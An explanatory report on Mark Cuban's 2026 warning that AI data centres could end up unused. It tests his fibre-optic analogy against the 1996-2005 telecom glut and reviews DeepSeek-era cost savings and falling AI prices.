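# Mark Cuban's warning that AI data centres could end up unused

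## What Mark Cuban said, and what would have to be true

Mark Cuban is an American entrepreneur and investor who made his fortune in the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since invested in several AI companies. In July 2026 he warned that many AI data centres could end up unused if AI came to need much less power and computing. An AI data centre is a large building full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Spending on these buildings has few precedents. *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives an expected total of $7 trillion by 2030. The money comes from the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta), AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the funds, banks and bondholders that finance them.

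Cuban has already lived through one such boom. He ran AudioNet, an early streaming company that became Broadcast.com, and sold it to Yahoo in 1999 for about $5.7 billion in Yahoo shares. He then protected those shares with a collar, a pair of options that limits the owner's losses in exchange for any gains above a set price. This let him keep his fortune when internet stocks collapsed. He later co-founded the drug-pricing company Cost Plus Drugs and spent years as an investor on the television show *Shark Tank*, and he owns a stake in the Dallas Mavericks basketball team (Fortune, 2025).

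Cuban's AI investments include Lovable, whose users build software by describing what they want, and Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video. He says he was Synthesia's first investor. He also has a stake in AMI, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded to develop "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Companies like these use computing power and would benefit if a glut made it cheap. Cuban could therefore gain from a glut, but that is no reason to think he is wrong.

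### The interview of 20 July

Cuban gave the warning to Jason Calacanis, an early-stage investor and podcast host, in All-In's *Mark Cuban on the AI Bubble* (2026). They spoke at an event with a live audience.

Calacanis opened by asking Cuban whether he was worried about a bubble. Cuban thought different people held the risk this time than in the dot-com bubble. In the 1990s, companies with no revenue and no traffic sold shares to the public, the shares rose 50 or 100 per cent, and people discussed them in taxis. He saw none of that in 2026. He therefore thought a collapse would spare "most people across the U.S.", but could "destroy a lot of VCs and a lot of funds", along with private equity. VCs are venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies; private equity firms buy established ones, usually with borrowed money. Cuban attributed this to competitive pressure, saying that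 fund managers once had to beat the market index and now have to beat rival funds full of Anthropic and SpaceX shares.

He then turned to debt. He said Google and Meta were putting all their cash flow into capital spending (long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) and borrowing on top of it, which he called "planning for perfection". Bond investors had been willing to lend. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025) reports that Meta's $30 billion bond sale in October 2025 drew the largest order book in the history of high-grade bonds, and that within weeks investors were ready to lend Oracle another $18 billion for a data centre campus.

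The published transcripts are machine-made, so the wording of this passage is uncertain in places, though not in ways that affect what came next. In one transcript Cuban mentions "our capital getting all the refunds", while another has "Owl Capital". He probably meant Blue Owl Capital, whose investors had been asking for their money back. Blue Owl is a large manager of private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers, outside the banks and the public bond markets. Calacanis's next remark appears as "a year bonds" in one version and "50-year bonds" in the other, which is surely right, since Alphabet had sold a 50-year bond the previous November.

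Cuban said that "if there's a price performance curve on AI that minimizes the power requirements", a lot of data centres would be "turned into pickleball courts". Calacanis took him to mean that the owners would fail to get electricity, but Cuban corrected him. He said everybody expects much more use of AI, "and there will be", but there will be technical breakthroughs as well. He compared this to optical fibre. Companies had rushed to lay cable, he said, then engineers raised the capacity of each fibre from 1 to 10 to 100 gigabits per second (he mistakenly said gigabytes), "and then there wasn't a fiber problem anymore". Calacanis added that this led to dark fibre, cable that carried no traffic, which buyers picked up for pennies on the dollar.

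Cuban also said that companies were committing tens of billions of dollars for 10 or 20 years ahead, and that "nobody can predict that". He wondered whether public hostility to data centres might be "protecting them". He did not elaborate, but he probably meant that a project blocked by local opposition cannot end up unused.

Press summaries dropped the "if". Six days after the episode, Rogelberg quoted Cuban as warning that a lot of data centres "are going to be turned into pickleball courts", and presented the reason as settled: AI will become cheaper to run, so the new capacity will not be necessary. The omission is partly excusable, because Cuban plainly expects the condition to come true. He asked Calacanis how AI could fail to improve as fibre had. But better efficiency alone would not leave data centres unused. Cuban also granted that use would "scale like everybody expects", so the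 outcome depends on whether efficiency rises faster than use, and he gave no figure for either.

Cuban told Calacanis that if he was "going to be wrong on the data centers", it would be "because of video". Today's leading models learned mostly from text and still images. Cuban believes the next ones will have to learn from video to understand physical events, and he has invested accordingly in AMI and in a company that is launching satellites to gather such footage. A few seconds of video hold far more data than a page of text, so training on video could require a great deal more computing.

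### From OpenAI's spending to a "debt bubble"

Cuban had voiced similar doubts before his July warning, on the Big Technology Podcast of 29 April. StationLM's *Mark Cuban* (2026) is a machine transcript of the episode, which the host, Alex Kantrowitz, recorded before an audience at what VoiceRank identifies as the Dallas Regional Chamber's Convergence AI event. When Kantrowitz noted that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and planned to spend more than $1 trillion on infrastructure, and asked about the return it would need, Cuban replied, "They'll never get it".

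He gave two reasons. The first was an early form of the July argument, that processing would get faster and cheaper sooner than people expected. The second was competition. Nobody yet knew whether AI models would turn out like streaming, where one company leads and several others make money, or like search, which effectively has one winner. Developers were raising and spending everything they could in the hope of being that winner, and a loser would have "spent a trillion dollars to be an app". He contrasted them with Apple, which had spent next to nothing and could plug other companies' models into its phones.

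In April, Cuban doubted that the announced sums would ever be spent: "It's not going to happen." In July, he pictured data centres that companies had built and could not use. This difference matters for testing either claim. Both can be partly true, but the more projects companies cancel before building them, the fewer data centres could end up unused.

Cuban's later remarks implied that more people could be hurt. On 28 July he posted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in AI data centres, was the sector's IPO (initial public offering), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Ordinary investors bought into the dot-com boom through IPOs, and the comparison suggests that they have bought into this one through Nvidia. TVBS's *輝達恐使AI熱潮泡沫化？* ("Could Nvidia turn the AI boom into a bubble?", 2026), a Taiwanese news report, grouped him with Michael Burry, the investor who bet against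 American mortgages before 2008. It said both men thought the industry depended so heavily on Nvidia that a rival's breakthrough or a misstep by Nvidia could bring the whole industry down. That is hard to reconcile with a bubble that spares most Americans, since a great many of them own Nvidia shares through pension and index funds.

In an August post, Cuban wrote of "chips as an asset class". According to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Mark Cuban Makes Cryptic Prediction About "Chips As An Asset Class"*, nobody could agree whether he was recommending chips or warning about them, so this report does not treat the post as evidence.

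The largest change came on 26 October, when Cuban told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *Diary of a CEO*, that the US "could get into a debt bubble" (Tiarsmith, *Mark Cuban Warns Hyperscaler Borrowing Could Create A "Debt Bubble"*, 2026). He said the hyperscalers were "borrowing more than they're making" while the federal government was also borrowing heavily. He put the yield on ten-year government bonds at about 5.2 per cent and the government's yearly interest bill at $1 trillion. If rates rose to 6, 8 or 10 per cent, he said, "something's got to give". He also said Nvidia was "subsidizing half the industry", referring to the money and guarantees it gives its own customers. He called himself the biggest proponent of AI there is. As in July, he presented the bubble as a possibility and gave no date.

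This mechanism differs from July's because the debt bubble can do damage even if data centres are full. Heavy borrowing by companies and government together pushes up interest rates for everyone who has a mortgage or pays tax. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing its podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, also attributed a rise in Treasury yields towards levels last seen before the 2008 crisis to AI financing. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had also warned about debt among suppliers. Fortune (2026) quoted its warning that if hyperscalers slowed their spending, "many borrowers across the supply chain" could struggle to replace the revenue and pay their debts.

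Cuban has claimed that hyperscalers borrow more than they make. In July he said, more precisely, that they spend all their cash flow and then borrow, which is easier to defend. Oracle is the clearest example of what worries him. Fortune reported that Oracle's cash flow for fiscal year 2026 was minus $23.7 billion, and that the company had nearly $130 billion of debt and another $260 billion of lease commitments on AI projects that had not yet begun.

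So by late October the possible losers included shareholders, suppliers and their lenders, and American taxpayers, as well as the venture and private equity funds Cuban had named in July. He has not withdrawn his statement that most people would be little affected, but the longer list makes it harder to defend.

### What a data centre is made of

Whether a disused data centre is worth anything depends on the part in question. A data centre needs land and a connection to the electricity grid. It also needs a building, transformers, batteries and backup generators to power the computers, and a cooling plant to remove their heat. The computers are racks of GPUs, the kind of chip that does the computing for AI, with memory and the cabling and network switches that connect them.

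Computers account for most of the cost of an AI data centre. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products made up about $35 billion. The other figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary a good deal from site to site.

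| Part | Rough share of cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | Two-thirds to three-quarters | About 5 or 6 years |
| Electrical equipment | 10 to 15 per cent | 15 to 25 years |
| Cooling | About 5 per cent | 15 to 20 years |
| Building | 5 to 10 per cent | 30 years or more |
| Land and grid connection | A few per cent | Decades; land does not wear out |

The lifetime of the chips is partly a matter of judgement. They rarely break after five years, but newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the old ones eventually stop being worth running. Companies have to guess when that will happen to prepare their accounts. Since January 2025, Meta has spread the cost of most of its servers over five and a half years. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in the same month.

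The comparison with fibre is weaker here. A buried cable lasts for decades, so its owner, or whoever bought it from the bankrupt owner, could wait for traffic to arrive. Most of a data centre's cost is in its chips, which age fastest, so an owner who waits five years for customers will lose most of the investment. The land, the building and the grid connection cost less but last longer. The grid connection matters most, because it can take years to obtain and a new owner could use it to power newer chips.

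### No power, no customers, no profit

A data centre can fail in three ways, and Cuban's argument concerns only one of them.

A data centre may sit unused because it has no power. The building is finished and the chips have arrived, but the utility has not connected the site or cannot supply enough electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. Calacanis first understood the pickleball remark this way, but Cuban meant nearly the opposite. A site without power is a sign that demand has grown faster than the grid can supply it, and the site would benefit if AI needed less power.

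A data centre can be unused because it has no power, or because it has power but no customers. Cuban is warning about the second case, which is the one comparable to dark fibre.

The third data centre loses money even though every chip is in use, because the rent does not cover the interest on the debt and the fall in the chips' value. More efficient chips can also cause this. If a newer chip does the same job for half the price, the owner of an older one may have to halve the rent to keep the customer, and can go bankrupt with the machines still running. *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story* (Diamandis, 2026) describes a company exposed to this risk, CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. In October 2026 it had more than $50 billion in loans and lease obligations, and some of its bonds had fallen so far in price that they yielded 15 or 16 per cent. Yields that high show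 that investors doubt CoreWeave can pay, but they are not evidence that its chips are idle.

News reports often don't distinguish between the three. Diamandis also relayed a forecast by Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Calacanis's co-hosts, that in 2027 a lot of computing would be paid for and sitting in inventory, "collecting dust". Chips might be in storage because they lack a grid connection or because they lack a customer, and Cuban would have been right only in the second case. Investors may lose their money either way, so a wave of bankruptcies could confirm his list of losers but be weak evidence about his forecast for the buildings.

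### The arithmetic of an empty data centre

A simple identity underlies the forecast:

computing needed = use × computing per unit of use

Use is the amount of AI work that people and companies want done. The industry commonly counts it in tokens, which are small pieces of text, and sets prices per token. Computing per unit of use is the chip time and electricity that a given piece of work takes. Better software and better chips both lower it.

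Suppose AI use grows tenfold while the computing needed per unit of use falls to a fifth. The total computing needed then doubles. If the computing per unit falls to a twentieth instead, the total halves, even though people use AI ten times as much. Cuban could therefore be right both that use will boom and that data centres will end up unused. To rebut him, critics would have to show that use will grow faster than efficiency, not just that it will grow.

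The resulting need for computing then has to be compared with capacity, including the data centres under construction. If every data centre starts out full and the need doubles while capacity triples, a third of the capacity will be idle, even though use grew faster than efficiency. If the need halves instead, five-sixths will be idle. If it grows fourfold, the tripled capacity will be too small. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much planned capacity companies can still cancel, which is why Cuban's doubts in April about the announced sums are relevant to his warning in July.

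The two terms on the right of the identity also influence each other. When AI work takes less computing, it usually becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. This rebound effect can be strong enough to raise the total computing needed. If prices fall exactly in step with computing per unit, the total grows when use rises by a larger factor than the price falls, and shrinks when use rises by a smaller one. For example, if the price falls to a fifth and use grows eightfold, the industry needs 60 per cent more computing, but if use only triples, it needs 40 per cent less. Video, Cuban's exception, would raise both terms, because it would create new uses and each would need more computing.

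Small differences in these rates have large effects over the 10 or 20 years of the commitments he objected to. If use grows by 60 per cent a year and the work done per unit of computing grows by 50 per cent, the need for computing nearly doubles in ten years. If the two rates are swapped, it falls by nearly half. No forecaster of AI can claim to know either rate to within ten percentage points over the next decade, so Cuban has good grounds for his narrower point that nobody can predict what such a contract will be worth.

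## The fibre-optic glut of 1996 to 2005

American network companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre-optic cable between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). They expected internet traffic to fill it. Traffic grew quickly, but most of the cable went unused and many of the companies went bankrupt. Cuban draws on this episode in his forecast for data centres. It is unusually well documented because Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs and later at the University of Minnesota, estimated actual traffic during the boom.

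### How the same glass came to carry more

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass. A laser at one end flashes on and off, and a detector at the other end reads the flashes as bits. In the mid-1990s a fast long-distance link ran at 2.5 gigabits per second, usually with one laser per strand. Engineers then raised each laser's speed to 10 gigabits per second. They also learned to send many slightly different colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own data, and separate them at the far end. They call this wavelength-division multiplexing.

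The two improvements multiply:

capacity of a fibre = number of wavelengths × speed per wavelength

Odlyzko's *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World* gives the example of a system with 80 wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each, which carries 800 gigabits per second. That is 320 times the capacity of a single wavelength at 2.5 gigabits per second, and the owner can add it without digging up the road. Cuban's sequence of 1, 10 and 100 gigabits describes only the speed of each wavelength. In the 1990s, adding wavelengths mattered far more than making each one faster, and carriers did not start using 100-gigabit wavelengths until around 2010, well after the crash.

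One strand with this equipment could have carried all the traffic on the American internet. Odlyzko estimated that the backbones (the main long-distance links) carried around 100,000 terabytes a month in late 2002, an average of about 300 gigabits per second. Carriers needed many strands because traffic has peaks and must reach many cities, but they needed far fewer than they had laid.

Laser Focus World explains that carriers could also add the equipment in stages, switching on as little as one channel at a time. Most of the extra capacity was therefore only potential, because the fibre could carry it but carriers had not yet bought the lasers.

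### A forecast wrong by a factor of 1,500

The builders relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In *off-topic*, a posting to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998, which attributed it to UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010) added three days later that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about their own network. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, James Crowe, the head of Level 3, which was laying fibre across the United States, cited a version of the claim to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand.

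In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated that monthly traffic on US backbones rose from 16 terabytes at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, or almost tenfold a year. Growth then slowed to about a doubling each year, by which they meant anything between 70 and 150 per cent, because most carriers did not publish their traffic. Even with that uncertainty, the two growth rates lead to very different traffic levels within a few years.

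| Years from the start | Traffic if it doubles yearly | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 160 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 25,000 |

A company that believed the 100-day figure would therefore have expected more than 1,500 times as much traffic after four years as actually arrived. It could have found the error with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from 1994 to 2000, each of 500 million internet users would have been moving 1.5 megabits per second around the clock, when most had modems that could carry only 0.028 megabits per second.

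Many forecasters also applied the internet's supposed growth to the whole long-distance network. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, shows that at the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only about 10 per cent of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100 per cent a year. Private lines and other business data services made up 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent. Voice calls made up the other 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent. Four years at those rates gives

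(0.10 × 2⁴) + (0.45 × 1.4⁴) + (0.45 × 1.1⁴) ≈ 4

so total demand should have grown about fourfold by the end of 2001, which is also Odlyzko's estimate of what happened.

Builders' fallback argument was that cheap capacity would create its own traffic. This rebound effect was weak over short periods. When the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, it announced that usage had been "brisk", but Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily figures that traffic had risen by less than a third. On the Swiss academic network's link to America, capacity grew by 165 per cent a year between 1996 and early 2001, while traffic grew by a steady 88 per cent, with only a brief spurt when the network tripled the capacity of a badly congested line.

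One reason was a shortage of local connections. *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reported that few homes and businesses had fibre. In Seattle, running fibre a few hundred feet from the street into a building could cost $200,000, according to *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (The Seattle Times, 2002). People with slow modems could not make much use of a cheap line from New York to Los Angeles.

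### How much of the fibre was dark

In June 2001 Deseret News reported that 95 per cent of American fibre was idle. According to an often repeated figure, 2.7 per cent was in use in 2002, and Fortune (2025) states that 85 to 95 per cent of the fibre from the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that a tenth of the fibres carried traffic and that a tenth of the wavelengths in those fibres were in use, so carriers were using about 1 per cent of the total capacity.

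Another consultancy, TeleChoice, disagreed. It studied 22 routes between large American cities in 2001 and concluded that 63 per cent were "at or near capacity", eWeek reported. Unlike the other firm, TeleChoice left out dark fibre, which has no lasers attached. There was a fair argument for doing so, because a high share of dark strands does not prove that companies made a mistake. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* points out that most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, so companies put in as many strands as they can while it is open, knowing that some may stay dark for decades.

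But TeleChoice also predicted that carriers would use up most of the available bandwidth on the major routes within three years, and this did not happen. In early 2006 there was still more than enough lit fibre, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006).

Prices are better evidence of a glut than the count of dark strands, and they collapsed. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million by mid-2001. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) cites TeleGeography's estimate that prices between major cities in the US and Europe had fallen by about 70 per cent a year for three years, which would leave them at less than 3 per cent of their starting level. Other reports of TeleGeography's work give slower falls. Light Reading reported that long-distance leases fell by 70 per cent over two years, and Wired that they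 fell by more than 90 per cent over four. The routes and dates differ, but on any of these figures a carrier that had borrowed against 1999 prices was in serious trouble, because even if its traffic doubled, a 70 per cent fall in price would cut its revenue by 40 per cent.

### Better equipment, duplicate cables and bad forecasts

Cuban blames the glut on engineering progress, and Odlyzko's figures can be used to check how much of it that explains. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the US grew about fivefold, and better equipment raised what each fibre could carry about a hundredfold. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold. The table removes one cause at a time. For simplicity, it assumes that the network was full in 1997, which it was not, so the comparison between rows matters more than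 the exact percentages.

| Case | Growth in potential capacity | Growth in demand | Share in use after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 500 times | 4 times | 0.8% |
| Better equipment, no new cable | 100 times | 4 times | 4% |
| New cable, no better equipment | 5 times | 4 times | 80% |
| Internet traffic doubling every 100 days | 500 times | About 2,500 times | All of it, with a shortage |

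On these numbers, Cuban is right about the capacity. Better equipment would have created a vast surplus even without any new cable, while the fivefold increase in cable would have been only slightly too much on its own.

The lost money needs a separate explanation, because most of the hundredfold improvement was potential that nobody had paid for. Companies spent tens of billions of dollars on trenches and cables because they believed the forecast in the last row, under which even 500 times the capacity would have been too little. The causes are hard to separate, though, since the same forecast also attracted money into research on optical equipment and so helped to improve it.

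Companies also laid fibre along the same routes as their competitors. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to competition, and Couper, Hejkal and Wolman argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003) that understanding the boom requires looking at changes in both regulation and technology. In Washington, D.C., each company laid its fibre "next to what was put there last month", as a consultant told Gerena, and the mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenches. The surplus was worst on the long routes between cities, according to Light Reading's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport* (2002).

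Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, went bankrupt despite forecasting demand accurately. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, reports that its business plan assumed traffic would double each year, which it did, but also that competitors would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. Instead, a large number of competitors, many inspired by the 100-day figure, built cables across the same oceans. An expansion into land networks also hurt the company.

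Economists disagree about whether overbuilding of this kind is a mistake. *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, models investors who cannot know how much a new technology will do until they have invested in it. Each round of spending that pays off rules out the more modest possibilities, so investors become more hopeful and spend more. Roughly, spending keeps accelerating if the chance that the technology has just reached its limit falls by more than half when it proves twice as powerful as before. Eventually investors overshoot, and Li regards the dark fibre of 2001 as an example. In the model, they knew this might happen and were still right to invest.

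That defence requires investors' beliefs to match the true odds, and Odlyzko's evidence suggests that in telecom they did not. Evidence from traffic figures against the 100-day claim "was always plentiful", Coffman and Odlyzko wrote, but hardly anyone looked at it. Li's account fits the wider technology boom better. Doms found in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* that falling prices could explain most of the growth in American spending on computers, software and communications equipment from 1994 to 1999, but named telecom services as one of two sectors that had plainly overinvested.

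### Who lost, and who bought the cable

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The glut was not the only cause of WorldCom's collapse, because the company had also inflated its profits by billions of dollars through accounting fraud. Shareholders in both companies lost everything, and holders of WorldCom's bonds recovered about 36 cents on the dollar.

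Suppliers' losses were as bad. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002, and the equipment maker Ciena's revenue dropped from $1.6 billion to $300 million. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, reported a one-year loss of $50.6 billion (*Is Fiber Glut Real?*, 2001). Most of that was a write-down of companies it had bought with its own overpriced shares.

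Several suppliers had made things worse by lending to their customers. A supplier would lend a new carrier the money to buy its equipment and then report the purchase as a sale. Peterson's *Vendor finance* counts such companies among the boom's biggest and most reckless lenders. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had committed $5.7 billion of credit to customers, and its Canadian rival Nortel $4.1 billion at the end of 2000. When a customer failed, the supplier lost both the loan and future orders. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to a carrier called NETtel, and after NETtel went bankrupt, the highest bid for all its assets was $21.4 million. Lucent had lent most aggressively, according to Tech Monitor, and one of its borrowers, the wireless carrier Winstar, stopped paying in 2001. Nvidia's support for its own customers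 has revived interest in these cases.

Workers lost heavily too. Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* reports that Lucent employed 153,000 people in 1999 and 29,800 in 2006, although some of those jobs moved to businesses that Lucent had spun off. Doms found that business spending on communications equipment across the economy fell by 21 per cent in 2001 and another 10 per cent in 2002. The drop in all information technology spending took 0.4 percentage points off American economic growth in 2001. Cuban expects most Americans to escape an AI collapse, but his own precedent, the fibre-optic glut, is not very encouraging on that point.

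Telephone and internet customers did well, though. Telecom services revenue barely moved, at $293 billion in 2000 and $294 billion in 2002, while the price of moving data fell. The buyers of bankrupt networks did best. A transatlantic cable that had cost the carrier 360networks $850 million sold for $18 million, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million. By early 2006 buyers were hurrying because prices seemed to be rising again. Level 3 had just bought a rival, WilTel, along with a large block of transatlantic capacity, and Google said dark fibre was part of its long-term plans.

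At the end of 2001, the fibre's potential capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand. If demand had doubled every year from then on and equipment had stopped improving, the gap would have closed in seven years. But CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* (2008) reports Odlyzko's estimate that internet traffic was growing by only 50 to 60 per cent a year by 2008. At that rate, closing the gap would have taken about eleven years. Equipment also kept improving, which raised potential capacity and delayed the date further.

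Some of the fibre was probably never used. O'Trakoun (2025) concludes in *Seeing Double*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that demand eventually caught up and the investment "did not go to waste". ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* claims that networks eventually used all the boom's dark fibre. Odlyzko, however, has the impression from talking to people in the industry that carriers never lit much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre had come on the market. They did use the empty ducts. Companies had often buried four ducts and filled one, and they later pulled the newer fibre through the other three. Odlyzko admitted that he had no hard data and asked the engineers on the mailing list for some. His account is more specific than the others, and it suggests that the ducts were the most durable part of what the boom built.

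### How far the comparison holds for AI

Internet traffic roughly doubled every year throughout the telecoms crash, but fibre capacity still went unused because supply also grew exponentially, and faster. This answers the most common objection to Cuban, that AI use is growing too fast for data centres to stand empty. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, wrongly argues that telecom was different because its demand was "merely linear".

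Alderson has a better argument about the speed of improvement. He estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 per cent a year, which comes to less than fourfold over four years. Fibre improved a hundredfold in the same time. If hardware were the only source of efficiency, existing data centres would begin to empty only if AI use grew by less than 40 per cent a year. Better software adds to the gain. It is a closer parallel to wavelength-division multiplexing than new chips are, because it gets more work out of equipment the owner already has, while new chips only make the old ones less competitive.

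A data centre's building and grid connection correspond to the glass in a fibre network, and its chips correspond to the lasers at the ends of the fibre. Odlyzko's 2002 paper *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* observed that the surplus of optical equipment was less severe than the surplus of glass, partly because the equipment became obsolete. Cuban's pickleball courts are buildings, so his analogy is more exact than it first appears. But cable and trenches made up much of a fibre network's cost, whereas the building does not make up much of an AI data centre's cost.

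This makes idle data centres much more expensive than idle fibre. The 360networks cable cost $10 million a year to run, a little over 1 per cent of its construction cost. Adding the construction cost itself, spread over 25 years, brings the owner's loss to about 5 per cent a year. In a one-gigawatt data centre at the prices Jensen Huang gave, Nvidia's products alone would lose value equal to more than a tenth of the centre's total cost each year, whether or not anyone used them. No company would install twenty times the chips it needed in case it had a use for them later, as carriers did with fibre, so unused AI capacity is unlikely to approach 95 per cent. If a glut did come, owners would lose money faster and bargain buyers would get less for their money, but the glut would end sooner because the surplus would shrink as the chips aged and nobody replaced them.

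Long contracts are a weakness in both the fibre and AI build-outs. Carriers sold undersea capacity on 25-year contracts, although a customer whose traffic doubled annually would need eight times as much capacity after three years. Odlyzko concluded that such a contract was useful for about three years and that companies should write off its cost over that period. Cuban made much the same complaint about AI commitments of 10 or 20 years.

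Investment is also on a comparable scale. Li calculates that American spending on equipment and intellectual property, including software, reached 11.5 per cent of GDP in 2000 and was only slightly lower in early 2026, with AI responsible for much of the recent rise. Li also compares competition between AI companies to a winner-takes-all race, in which every company invests as if it will be the one to serve the market. Global Crossing's bankruptcy shows the danger of investing this way. An AI company could forecast demand correctly and still be left with empty data centres because its competitors had built for the same customers.

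## DeepSeek and the falling price of AI, 2025 to 2026

On 27 January 2025, a year and a half before Cuban's warning, investors acted on much the same reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI model that rivalled the best American ones and had apparently cost very little to train. Investors reasoned that if good AI needed so few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, a loss of close to $600 billion and the biggest in one day for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Barchart noted that the previous record was Nvidia's own loss of $279 billion in September 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that shares fell more than 15 per cent at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, and nearly 8 per cent at ASML, which supplies TSMC with machines.

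Those investors were right that AI would become much cheaper, but so far they have been wrong about how companies would respond. The largest four are on course to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2024.

### What the $6 million paid for

The training cost in the headlines was just under $6 million. It came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which the company built R1, the "reasoning" model that caused the alarm. DeepSeek had used H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules, and it priced them at an assumed rent:

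2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

This figure covered the final training run of V3. As DeepSeek said at the time, it left out earlier research and test runs. It also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost only about $294,000. The figure can therefore be compared with what another company spent on computing for its final run, but not with that company's whole budget.

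Training happens once, while a company pays to run the model every time someone uses it, but much the same techniques make both cheaper.

Some of the savings come from ordinary engineering. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account of using its GPT-5.6 Sol model to speed up its own software. Chips often sit idle while they wait for data, and Sol found calculations that OpenAI could do in advance, skip or run side by side.

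DeepSeek's best-known saving came from using only part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Most of them belong to separate groups called experts, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent, and takes about as much computation as it would in a far smaller model. The owner still has to keep all 671 billion in memory, which takes many chips, so the method is most economical when many users share them.

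DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The shorter numbers take half the memory, and chips designed for them can do about twice as many calculations a second. Rounding errors can add up, so DeepSeek kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision.

Operators can also save money by storing a model's intermediate results. If a hundred employees ask about the same contract, the model then needs to process it only once. For its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model, Google charges $1.50 per million tokens of new input and $0.075 for stored input, a twentieth as much, according to Willison. Another method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, so that developers can use the small one for routine work.

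These savings multiply, so a company that halves the cost of each calculation and does a fifth as many calculations cuts its costs to a tenth. Better chips add further savings each year.

### How fast AI became cheaper

The price falls are steepest when researchers compare models of equal ability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of competing models. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best of 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in March 2025 that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold.

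The best measurement of energy use comes from Google, whose researchers reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, one thirty-third as much as a year earlier. The median is a poor guide to the long and difficult requests that use the most power, and Google left out images and video.

Customers did not stay with the models of 2023, so none of these figures is a good estimate of how much computing per unit of use has fallen. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price developers paid per token barely changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and moving between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. As old abilities became cheap, developers switched to better models that cost about as much as the old ones had.

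Alphabet gave a more useful figure in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, saying it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 per cent over 2025. At that rate, it could do about four and a half times as much work for the same money. The figure covers whatever models customers were using by the end of the year. However, "unit" could mean several things, and part of the saving came from keeping the chips busier.

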